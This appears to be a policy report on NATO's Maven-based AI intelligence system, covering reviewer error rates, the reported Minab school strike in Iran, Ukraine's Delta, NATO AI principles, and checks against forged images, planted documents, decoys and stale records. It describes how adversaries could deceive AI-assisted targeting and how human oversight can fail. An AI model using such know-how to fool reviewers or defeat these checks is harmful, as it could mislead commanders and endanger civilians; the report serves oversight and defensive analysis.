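### How review can cancel its own gains

Reviewers can undo the benefit of catching a model's errors if they also reject its correct answers. Suppose a model assesses 400 items and gets 20 (5%) wrong. If reviewers correct 60% of those errors, they fix 12 and miss 8. If they also wrongly change 12 of the 380 correct assessments, the total returns to 20 errors.

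| Correct items wrongly overturned | New errors | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| 1% | about 4 | about 12 |
| 3.2% | 12 | 20 |
| 10% | 38 | 46 |

At 3.2%, the reviewers have done a great deal of work and left as many errors as they started with. At 10%, they have more than doubled the number. The break-even rate is:

f = e × c / (1 − e)

Here e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct items they can overturn before review does more harm than good. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and reviewers still catch 60% of its errors, f falls from 3.2% to 0.6%. Reviewers of a more accurate model therefore have to overturn a smaller share of its correct items for review to help.

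This count weights all errors equally, but missing a real launcher may be much worse than reporting one that is not there. A headquarters can also avoid some of the harm by treating a reviewer's objection as a request for a second look instead of a final correction. The second look takes time but gives someone a chance to bring in new evidence. In either case, a headquarters cannot tell whether review is helping if it measures only how many errors its reviewers catch.

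### A deceiver with months to prepare

The 60% in the example holds only if reviewers catch the same share of errors every month. A skilled deceiver would try to create the errors they miss. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An adversary could exploit this by leaving a data feed alone for months while analysts learned to trust it, then falsifying one important image.

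These experiments were too short to test that. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, the intelligence analysts' session lasted 90 minutes, and the Air Force trials lasted about two weeks. The participants also faced random or planted errors, not an opponent who studied their habits and adapted.

Long experience could help or hurt a reviewer. An analyst who has watched one port for ten years may notice that a ship is at the wrong berth, which a cadet would miss. But the same analyst may also have firm expectations that a deceiver can exploit, as in Whaley's historical cases. Short tests on unfamiliar pictures measure neither effect.

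The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of authority. A cadet could reject the AI's advice without contradicting a superior or holding up an attack. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even if no individual is biased. They suggest testing this effect with teams.

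Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In their experiment, either the adviser made a recommendation or the round ended. But an adversary who hides a launcher from a satellite or removes a ship from an image is trying to prevent an alert, and a reviewer who checks only the system's reports would then have no report to check.

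## What use in the wars in Iran and Ukraine shows

Armed forces have used software like MSS NATO against real targets, under pressures that no experiment reproduces. Much of what the public knows about this use comes from anonymous officials. The rest comes from governments and companies that have an interest in defending their conduct, or from journalists and researchers without inside access.

### Maven on the first day in Iran

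The best-known claim is that the US version of Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. AFCEA attributes this to "recent reports". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* instead reports that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. Suggested targets are not necessarily struck, and neither account shows how many of the targets struck came from the software.

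The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) gives the fullest description, drawing on more than a dozen unnamed people. Maven suggested targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, then helped to assess the strikes afterwards. The New York Times (2026) described a narrower role for Claude, which "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone nominates and approves it.

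Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said on the record in March that AI tools had cut work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name a product. In a lawsuit against the US government, Anthropic referred to the use of its tools, but its filing cited media reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

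Even at a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, officers could have spent longer reviewing each one because target lists were prepared in advance. According to the Post, the United States had been developing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" preparing their lists. The hurry may have affected the final checks more. CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review.

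Brian Hudson's opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for the later claim that Maven "supported" almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. This figure is harder to use because "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) bases its account on interviews, video, satellite images and human rights reports.

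The school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been part of the base until Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. Some pupils were Guard officers' children and others came from local families. When bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., the staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children.

Accounts differ on when the missile hit. The provincial governor said about 10:45. A father told the Washington Post that he arrived at around 11:20, was waiting at the door when the attack began, and heard three or four large explosions. However, a media organisation with government ties was present when he spoke. Several munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

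Airwars, a London group that documents harm to civilians, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The adults included 26 members of staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. Airwars estimates the total at between 157 and 168. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media gave 168, and early reports citing them gave at least 175. The Airwars count is the best supported because the group identified the victims individually.

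The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported in September that the UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. This would rule out a missile that missed the base, whether by accident or because of GPS interference. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its findings are not legally binding, and the US State Department rejected them.

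### How journalists examined the strike

Reporters could not reach the site, and Iran had shut down the internet. They relied on satellite images and videos instead.

Old images showed that the building was a school. The Post's reporters and outside experts found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017.

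Newer images helped date and map the damage. One taken about 15 minutes before the time the governor reported showed the complex intact. Merlyn Thomas of BBC Verify, quoted by GIJN, said her team used Planet's high-resolution images to analyse several strikes on the base and the school. News organisations concluded from such images that a precision weapon had hit the school.

A satellite image taken afterwards cannot identify a missile in flight, so investigators turned to video. Eight munitions experts who reviewed one clip for the Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Bellingcat compared the clip with footage of a Tomahawk over Tehran. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has. The clip did not show the missile that hit the school, so the case against the United States also depended on the damage and the timing.

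Journalists outside government fused commercial and open-source data within days, and an early US military assessment agreed with their findings. They did this before the tighter restrictions on commercial images of the region took effect. They could not establish how many munitions hit the school or why the United States had aimed at it.

President Trump later suggested, without evidence, that imagery showing fragments of an American missile at the site might be AI-generated. A forgery detector would provide only weak evidence against that claim. The agreement between old and new satellite images, video and what is known about who has that type of missile is much stronger evidence, because a forger would have had to fake them all consistently.

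### What reportedly went wrong

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the explanations differ greatly in standing.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Preliminary US assessment, described by unnamed officials; outside reconstructions agree |
| The school was the intended point of impact | Finding of the UN mission, which the United States rejects |
| An analyst had identified the school years earlier | Unnamed US official and press reports |
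| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed sources |
| The US list of protected sites was out of date | Named former official |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Press reports citing US officials |
| There is no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault | Company statement |

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for this site was probably either DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff. Iran's navy had not been among DIA's top priorities, according to the New York Times, which may help explain why nobody corrected the record.

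In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, according to an LA Times account summarised by The Decoder. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. The content of the faulty record is uncertain. One person told the Post that the building was listed as a factory, while CNN's sources said the military believed the site was a naval base.

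Outdated imagery is not a complete explanation. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. Clear imagery from 2019 should already have shown the wall and the separate entrances, and probably the play area. If both reports are right, newer imagery might not have saved the school unless someone had also questioned the label attached to it.

A more serious allegation came in July. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had, for "expediency", bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of the sources believed this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were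 part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, but does not identify that platform as Maven.

If this account is correct, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it, which is almost the opposite of automation bias. Commanders may also have stopped treating the warning as informative because so many old records carried it. The sources do not report how many did.

Staff cuts may have removed another check. Wes Bryant, who began working at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped the office from updating its lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant said colleagues already knew the list was out of date. His account describes the system in general and does not establish that an updated list would have included this school.

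None of these accounts attributes the false record to Iranian deception. If they are right, the United States relied on an old entry in its own database, and checks for forged images or spoofed positions would not have caught the error.

A much simpler check might have helped. Software could refuse to pass on a target until a person had confirmed its current use from an image taken after a set date. Commercial satellites would make this affordable for thousands of sites, which is an argument for the kind of fusion that Zuber and Herr propose. NATO's grades for sources and information would not replace this check, because a report can keep its B2 grade long after someone else has taken over the building.

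### Whether AI was to blame

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) lists over-reliance on AI among the causes US officials have given to the press. Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

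These statements settle little, because a company may be unable to see what a customer does with its model on a classified network, and Palantir's denial is hard to assess while the Pentagon keeps its evidence secret. Officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but the findings have not been published.

One former senior defence official warned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI had picked the school, because the site had very probably been on a target list already. The official seems right on that point, since the reported mistake in the record was years old and a planner with a paper list could have repeated it.

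The software is more likely to have mattered by speeding up targeting. If Maven let commanders work through far more targets than analysts could recheck, it would have made an old mistake more likely to reach a missile crew, even if all its calculations were correct. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that supplying models with current and accurate data was the biggest challenge, and that a faster war needs checks to catch bad targets. Nobody has shown publicly that the pace caused this error.

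Human approval was part of the process. In US practice, legal advisers review a proposed target and a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. The Post could not establish who approved the school as a target. Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision may be true, but their approval may still offer little protection if the record they are approving is false.

### The unpublished inquiry

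Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Michigan Public (2026), the military opened a formal investigation in March, and investigators were to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April, which CENTCOM then held.

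CNN's sources objected that leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the formal investigation replaced this stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years. Both explanations are possible, but the sources also said that CENTCOM let only a few officers see the interview material, while commanders who might have learned from it were still ordering strikes.

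Cooper came closest to a public admission on 19 May, when he said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to the newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible, but in July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might explain the strike. That month, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure from Congress. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials meant to wait until after the November elections to release the inquiry's findings. They were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

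After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### Delta and the two-minute strike

In Ukraine's Delta system, a satellite image might show where vehicles have gathered, radar might detect one moving, and a drone might then confirm what it is. An artillery crew that can see all this on one map does not have to wait for a report to pass through several headquarters.

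Zuber and Herr claim that Delta cut the time between detection and engagement from about 72 hours to about two minutes. They cite a November 2025 Business Insider article, but do not explain who measured the times, how many strikes the figures cover, or whether both figures concern the same kind of target.

The last point matters most. The note quotes Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for innovation, as saying that short-range weapons near the front give the fastest response, while long-range strikes follow a longer and more carefully planned cycle. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 3.3 kilometres in two minutes, so a two-minute strike needs a weapon that is already close to the target or much faster. Two minutes is too short for a raid on a depot hundreds of kilometres away. If the 72 hours included such raids, the comparison exaggerates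 what Delta achieved.

Other changes may account for some of the time saved. Zuber and Herr cite an estimate that autonomous navigation raised drones' success in engaging targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. They also mention cheap AI vision modules and commercial radar satellites. The claim about Delta is still plausible, since removing several layers of reporting could easily save hours.

The satellites probably contributed least to the two-minute strikes, because a drone already watching the target will normally supply the final sighting, even if a satellite passes overhead every hour. Drone crews can use satellite images to decide where to look. But if NATO lacked drones and weapons near the target, it could buy a lot of commercial imagery and still take much longer than two minutes to strike.

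The figure also measures only speed. A crew that attacks within two minutes of a detection has little time to notice that a tank is a wooden decoy.

Zuber and Herr do not recommend copying Ukraine's approach in full. Ukraine has a single national command and accepted weaker security in parts of its cloud to gain speed, while NATO would have to respect the secrecy rules of 32 states. Delta has exchanged data in NATO interoperability tests, but this does not remove the political delays of working across 32 states.

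### How accurately Maven recognised objects

The best-known public figures for Maven's accuracy are from 2024. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

These results predate NATO's purchase and the language models now attached to Maven. Developers have since retrained the detector, so the results are weak evidence of how it performs now. They also don't include a false alarm rate. The drop in performance in snow is still a useful warning for an alliance that exercises in the Arctic, because an average over good and bad weather can hide the fact that a system barely works in winter.

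The figures reported from Iran cover targets and hours, but not what share of the targets were correct. Dividing the known mistake at Minab by the 5,500 targets struck by 11 March would not give a meaningful error rate, because mistakes that killed fewer people or destroyed an empty building may never have become public. Even a 1% error rate would mean 55 wrong targets out of 5,500.

Better object recognition would not necessarily have saved the school either. The missile hit the building planners had chosen, but they were wrong about what the building was used for.

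### What carries over to MSS NATO

MSS NATO shares Maven's software base, so the benefits of bringing scattered data together should carry over to some extent, but the reported time savings may not. Because NATO has different data, models and rules, Claude's performance in Iran is weak evidence of how well NATO's system will answer questions. It may soon be weak evidence about American systems too, since the US government was already replacing Claude on its networks by March.

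The failure to connect the analyst's note to the target database is more relevant. MSS NATO is mainly meant to connect databases, and a well-connected system might have shown the note beside the target. But NATO staff are also building their own applications, and Colonel David told AFCEA in June that NATO had selected ten outside prototypes from 425 submissions to integrate into the system. If any new application doesn't also update the shared record, a correction entered there could fail to reach other users.

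Secrecy could produce the same result even when the software works properly. For example, one ally's analyst might record that a building has become a school but mark the note for national use only. Under the access rules, an officer from another country would see the target but not the note. An alert that conflicting information exists, with the name of the office to call, could warn the officer without revealing the ally's source.

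## Rules and checks for validation and human oversight

In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, told a conference of satellite companies and intelligence staff that the alliance had no designed route for bringing in commercial data. The data enter "mostly through exceptions and workarounds", he said, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*. APSS had been in service for five months by then, so NATO evidently bought the images before it had finished writing the rules for using them.

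An exception may be adequate for one image, but staff have to negotiate the next exception from scratch, and nobody can program a computer to follow an arrangement recorded only in two officers' emails.

Lynch expected AI to make this harder. He described two member states that each train a national model on their own images, with their own labels and priorities, and then send contradictory reports to a NATO commander, who has no agreed basis for choosing between them.

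Such reports can conflict even if neither model has misread an image. Suppose one country's labellers marked every landing craft as a warship, while another's marked only ships with guns. One model might report six warships in a port and the other two, and the commander would mistake the difference in labelling for a factual disagreement. Agreement could also mislead him, because two models trained on the same commercial images may miss the same things.

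Lynch wants the allies to agree on how to train and document models, how to identify in a report which model produced it, and what confidence level a model's output must reach before staff may use it. He also asks for common metadata (the information attached to a file, such as its date and sensor) and for interfaces that new partners can connect to without custom engineering. For commercial data in general, he lists usage policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and release rules.

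The confidence threshold may be the hardest of these to agree on. At a score of 0.9, one model's detections might be right 95% of the time and another's only 70%. A single threshold for all 32 allies would therefore be of little use unless somebody had tested each model and converted its scores to a common scale.

Reports of the speech differ. Wentling paraphrased Lynch as wanting one common AI model across NATO, while Breaking Defense quoted him as asking for "common AI model documentation". The direct quotation is better evidence of what he asked for. Common documentation is also the safer policy, because a single model would end the contradictions but lead every headquarters to make the same mistakes.

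### NATO's principles for using AI

NATO does have general rules for AI. Its defence ministers endorsed a first AI strategy in October 2021, and in the public summary NATO and its members commit to six principles for the systems they develop or consider deploying:

| Principle | What NATO and its members commit to |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies |
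| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility |
| Explainability and traceability | Make applications appropriately understandable, and verify and validate them |
| Reliability | Define each use explicitly, then test safety, security and robustness for that use throughout the system's life |
| Governability | Allow appropriate human involvement, detect unintended consequences, and be able to switch a system off |
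| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data |

The word "appropriate" is so broad that a commander who reads a one-line summary and one who opens every image could both claim appropriate involvement.

The reliability principle is more demanding, and it is hard for a large language model to meet. A developer can easily define what a ship detector is for and test it on images of ships. An LLM on MSS NATO may be asked about subjects as different as fuel stocks and a missile site. To follow the principle, NATO would need either to test the main kinds of question separately or to restrict the model to those it had tested.

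NATO also promised in 2021 to assess risks before deploying AI, and recommended security certification with audits that "stress-test" systems against interference. These measures come closest to the validation that Zuber and Herr call for.

Allied leaders endorsed a revised strategy in July 2024. In the summary, NATO kept the six principles and called it vital to use technologies such as generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It acknowledged that a multi-purpose model carries different risks from one built for a single task. It also planned an alliance-wide testing and validation system that would use test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence technology companies.

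The revised summary has much less on deception of NATO's own systems. Its passage on adversaries focuses on disinformation that might affect elections or demoralise societies, and does not mention forged data in an intelligence database. The full strategy may cover this. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO had released only the summary, with few details.

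### The Review Board and its certification standard

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to put the principles into practice. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society. According to NATO (2022), leaders of AI projects in NATO's own bodies must periodically assess how well they follow the principles, and the board produces guidance and tools to help them.

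Self-assessment has a weakness, because project leaders who want their system in service also evaluate it. But they know the system better than anyone else, so self-assessment can still reveal problems, especially if an outsider reads the answers.

The board's main product was to be a certification standard. NATO described it as a "process standard", meaning that it would cover how a team develops and manages a system. A good process makes errors less likely, but a commander could not learn from such a certificate what share of vehicles a model misses in snow.

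Work on NATO's AI certification standard began in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023) reported that in late November David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, still described the standard as work in progress. Three years later, the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November, lists the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard without announcing it, or may be using a draft internally.

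The same page lists no separate policy for generative AI, so the 2024 strategy appears to be the main public text on it. In *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a public slide presentation, Nguyen (2024), an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed among the main challenges a shortage of good data, models that remain a "black box", and technology that outpaces rules and standards.

### What is binding, and what NATO publishes

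NATO's own bodies have stricter obligations than its members do. The last row of the table comes from the Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO (2026) published in January.

| Rule | NATO's own bodies | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Commitment | Commitment, as a baseline beside any national principles |
| Self-assessments | Project leaders complete them periodically | Optional |
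| Certification standard | Must comply once NATO issues it | Optional |
| Digital strategy | "Shall strive" to meet its goals and apply its principles | Advice, which becomes mandatory on joining a shared network for NATO operations |

NATO cannot order a state to hand over an image, but the condition on shared networks lets it require a state that joins an operation's network to label its data in the agreed way. NATO mentions a compliance mechanism in the digital strategy without explaining how it works. International law binds states even if they have not completed NATO's forms.

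In the same strategy, NATO promises to accelerate the use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles. In 2021 the allies had committed to using AI "in accordance with" them. The change may just be loose drafting, because NATO still presents the principles as current policy, but a project leader under time pressure would find the newer wording easier to satisfy.

NATO has published very little about compliance. Its public pages on the strategies and the Review Board include no completed system assessments. AFCEA's account of MSS NATO's approval mentions security accreditation but no review against the six principles. The digital strategy lists several measures of progress, including gains in effectiveness that NATO attributes to AI, but not an error rate. NATO plans to add more measures in later documents.

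A military organisation can publish more than this without giving away secrets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) publicly describes Britain's work on responsible AI at a high level, as part of a commitment to transparency. The US Defense Department offers its project teams a public toolkit, hosted by Tradewind AI, for evaluating their own AI systems. Both publications let outsiders see which questions staff are supposed to ask, though neither shows that a particular model is accurate.

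The political agreement behind NATO's principles has also weakened. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the second Trump administration cast aside many of the concerns that shaped NATO's strategy. It cites a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced AI, and a Pentagon strategy with the same aim. Europeans had assumed that the American systems they bought would keep complying with the shared principles. ICDS wants Europe to build its own AI industry, and this argument helps justify that goal. Regardless of that goal, NATO cannot accept assurances from American or European suppliers in place of its own tests.

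GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that NATO and European Union rules and testing frameworks could diverge. A company that passed one organisation's tests might then have to start again with the other's.

### Provenance and signed images

Analysts should first establish where an incoming image came from, before a model processes it. Established satellite companies deliver images with metadata that identify the sensor, time, place and chain of custody, which is the record of everyone who handled the file from order to delivery. Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews in *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* that if this chain is intact, "nobody outside the organization could have touched an image".

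A digital signature can back up such a record. The supplier's computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file and signs it with a secret key. The customer recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one pixel since signing, the hashes differ and the check fails. Checking a signature is far more reliable than looking for traces of forgery, since the best detector in the Oak Ridge tests missed 28% of unfamiliar fakes.

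Wood's wording does not cover people inside the organisation, and a signature does not protect against them either. The picture of Volkel Air Base with trees painted over its weapons storage area could have carried a valid signature from the company that sold it. NATO therefore needs to know at what point the supplier signs a file. Suppliers have legitimate reasons to change an image, such as correcting it for the slope of the ground, so ideally they would sign the earliest practical version and record each later step. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose any deliberate alteration.

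Images from social media usually have no digital signature, and a screenshot of a signed image doesn't keep the signature. An analyst can still test whether the claimed origin of such an image is possible. Luke Fischer, who heads the imagery marketplace SkyFi, pointed out that anyone can check a picture's stated time against the satellite's published orbit. The caption is false if the satellite was over Brazil when it supposedly photographed another part of the world.

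Analysts can also check whether the sensor could have recorded the image as shown. On 28 February an account using MizarVision's name posted a colour picture of a burning ship at an Iranian naval base. The picture closely resembled a Vantor image from the WorldView-1 satellite, which records only in black and white. Vantor concluded that someone had used AI to colour its image. SpaceNews attributes the post to MizarVision itself, although MizarVision had said that all accounts in its name were impostors.

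A genuine picture with one aircraft added would pass both tests.

Provenance is also of limited use against false signals. A signed AIS record would prove which receiver picked up a message and when, but the ship's reported position could still be forty kilometres wrong.

NATO can already record this information in metadata that follows STANAG 5636, the common specification it uses under its 2025 data strategy. The strategy also sets the goal that users and systems should be able to assess the integrity of data. Its public summary does not require signatures on images, though more detailed technical rules might.

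### Grades, dates and a second sensor

Once an image has passed these checks, an evaluator can grade it on NATO's scale, which uses a letter for the reliability of the source and a separate number for the credibility of the information. AI output makes the two easy to confuse. Staff should not list a model as the source, because it has not observed anything itself. If a model finds a launcher in an image from a usually reliable supplier, the supplier gets a B, but the report of a launcher might get only a 3 ("possibly true") until somebody confirms it.

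Fusion then needs to preserve the grades. A B2 and an E4 have no sensible average, so the software would have to attach a grade to each claim instead of to the whole paragraph. It should also keep an identifier for the original observation, so that repetition cannot raise a claim from "possibly true" to "confirmed".

Grades also go out of date at different speeds. A cargo ship travelling at 12 knots covers 72 nautical miles, or about 133 kilometres, in six hours, so a recorded position is soon useless. An airfield's runway may stay in place for fifty years. A single age limit for all records would be too loose for the ship and needlessly strict for the runway.

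A better rule would set an age limit for each kind of fact and block the use of any older fact in targeting until someone had confirmed it again. A block is better than a warning because, if the press accounts of Minab are right, commanders bypassed the warnings they had. The limit would have to apply to the record of what a building is used for as well as to its image. Staff reportedly looked at the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, and each look could have reset a limit based only on when the building was last viewed. NATO's published strategies set no such limits, though its detailed intelligence and targeting procedures may.

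The next step for important claims is to confirm them with a sensor that the same trick would not fool. In the invented air defence example, confirmation from one such sensor raised the probability from 51% to 84%. Adam Maher, whose company Ursa Space Systems compares optical, radar, AIS and open-source data for its customers, told SpaceNews that anyone can now verify imagery with a second source. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but fact-checkers used much the same method to expose the wartime forgeries.

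The right second source depends on what might be wrong. Another company's photograph can reveal that an image file was edited, but detecting a plywood decoy aircraft requires a different kind of sensor.

### Documenting and testing the model

Model documentation would help Lynch's commander weigh his two contradictory reports. A useful record would list the model's version, training images, labelling rules, test conditions, and known failures. Suppose one model detects twelve vehicles at a snow-covered depot and the other detects none. If the second model's record shows that its training images were all taken in summer, the commander has a good reason to discount its result.

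Documentation describes the past, so NATO would also need to test each model on the kind of material an enemy might supply. The test set could include edited images, photographs of decoys, several reports that share one origin, outdated records and planted documents. It should also include plenty of reliable material, so that a model cannot score perfectly by rejecting everything.

It takes many tests to show that a model rarely fails on deceptive inputs. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would still have about a 4.6% chance of handling 60 such inputs without a mistake (0.95⁶⁰), so that result only just rules out a 5% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in the same way would take about 300 inputs without a mistake. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of deception tested, and an adversary could invent a new one.

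Repeating the test for each new version takes time, while NATO's other policies encourage speed. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of 2025, allies aim to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months at most. The plan includes NATO standards of approval. A NATO test range in Latvia began its first testing and validation campaign in March 2026, but that campaign was for uncrewed systems, not models that process intelligence reports.

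### Evidence links and approval logs

In the experiment with 308 people, showing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, so each factual claim in a model's answer should link to its evidence. The link has to lead to the passage or part of the image that supports the claim, because an analyst with two minutes will not search a 4,096-pixel scene for a truck.

A link proves only that a document exists. Someone might have planted the document to deceive, or the model might have cited a real report that doesn't support the sentence. Software can check that the link works, but a person still has to read the document.

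The last check is a record of who approved the result. It should also show which version of the model wrote the answer, what evidence the reviewer opened, what they changed and why, and any block or warning they overrode. This record would help put NATO's principle of clear human responsibility into practice. It would also let a headquarters count how often reviewers reject correct answers, which can cancel out the benefit of catching errors.

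The log cannot show whether an officer paid attention, because someone can open an image, wait a minute without studying it and press "approve". Such approvals would soon fill the log if headquarters rewarded quick approvals or disciplined people only for the strikes they delayed. Regular checks of a random sample of decisions, including approvals that nobody has complained about, would give a better idea of the quality of review.

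### What the "not for targeting" tag does

MSS NATO already enforces one kind of rule in software. A member state may supply a commercial image on condition that nobody uses it to choose targets. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, the head of AI at Task Force Maven, told AFCEA that he can tag the image "not for targeting" in its metadata, which keeps it out of targeting workflows so that users can't use it there by mistake.

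NATO staff write the rules, and Lubecke said that the system cryptographically binds the owner's restrictions to data moving between applications. This improves on a caveat typed at the top of an email, which an officer can overlook. It is also the sort of designed pathway that Lynch wants, at least for this one restriction.

The tag records what the owner permits, not whether the image is accurate, so the targeting workflow would show a forged image that had no tag and leave out an accurate one that did. Staff could also come to read a missing tag as approval, when it may only mean that nobody added one.

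Restricted information could also leak through text. If an LLM can read the tagged image for general intelligence work, it might write "launchers at the northern end of the quarry" in a summary. Unless that sentence inherits the tag, the information could reach the targeting staff without the picture. AFCEA's article does not explain how MSS NATO treats such summaries.

The tag could even remove a safeguard. If the newest picture of a target showed a playground, but its supplier had barred its use for targeting, a filter that hid the picture from targeting staff would leave them with an older image in which the building still looked like a barracks. NATO could avoid this by letting restricted images halt an attack but never support one, if the owners agreed. Many might, since they presumably object to helping choose targets.

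### Matching checks to failures

No single check covers every possible failure, so NATO would need several. The table matches each failure with the check most directly relevant to it. A determined adversary could look for most of the gaps.

| Failure | Check that addresses it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Signature and custody record, or another image of the same place | The supplier may have altered the file before signing it |
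| Spoofed signal | Radar or radio-signal data that do not depend on the target's own GNSS receiver | No suitable sensor may have been overhead at the time |
| Decoy | A different kind of sensor, and repeated images | The adversary may have prepared for both |
| Stale record | An age limit that blocks use until someone confirms the fact again | Someone may renew the date without questioning the label |
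| Shared origin | An identifier that stays with the original observation | An ally may withhold it, or software may drop it |
| Model error | Tests on realistic and deceptive inputs, and links to the evidence | New conditions or a new version may bring new errors |
| Planted document | Vetting before a document enters the database, with public posts kept separate | A trusted source may repeat the false claim |
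| Reviewer over-reliance | A judgment by the reviewer before he sees the model's answer, and audits of approvals | Time pressure, and errors designed to look ordinary |

The checks for stale records and shared origins are probably the most useful for the effort involved. They need dates, identifiers and some discipline, and they help even when no adversary is involved. Decoys take the most resources to address because identifying them often requires another sensor in the right place at the right time.

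### Speed and human involvement

All these checks take time, and NATO's officers disagree about how much time to spend on them. Citing the war in Ukraine, Lubecke argues that some of the world's most experienced soldiers now belong to countries hostile to NATO, and that the alliance can make up the difference only if its data move quickly to wherever someone needs them. He therefore wants machines to pass data directly to one another, with people involved "when they have to" and able to change the outcome if a fight goes badly. He contrasts his team's cycles of days or weeks with NATO's older effort to connect its members' networks, which has made slow progress for a decade.

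Lynch argues that the path to an advantage from AI "runs primarily through governance, not necessarily through additional capability". A faster link between two national systems would only speed up delivery of the contradictory reports he describes.

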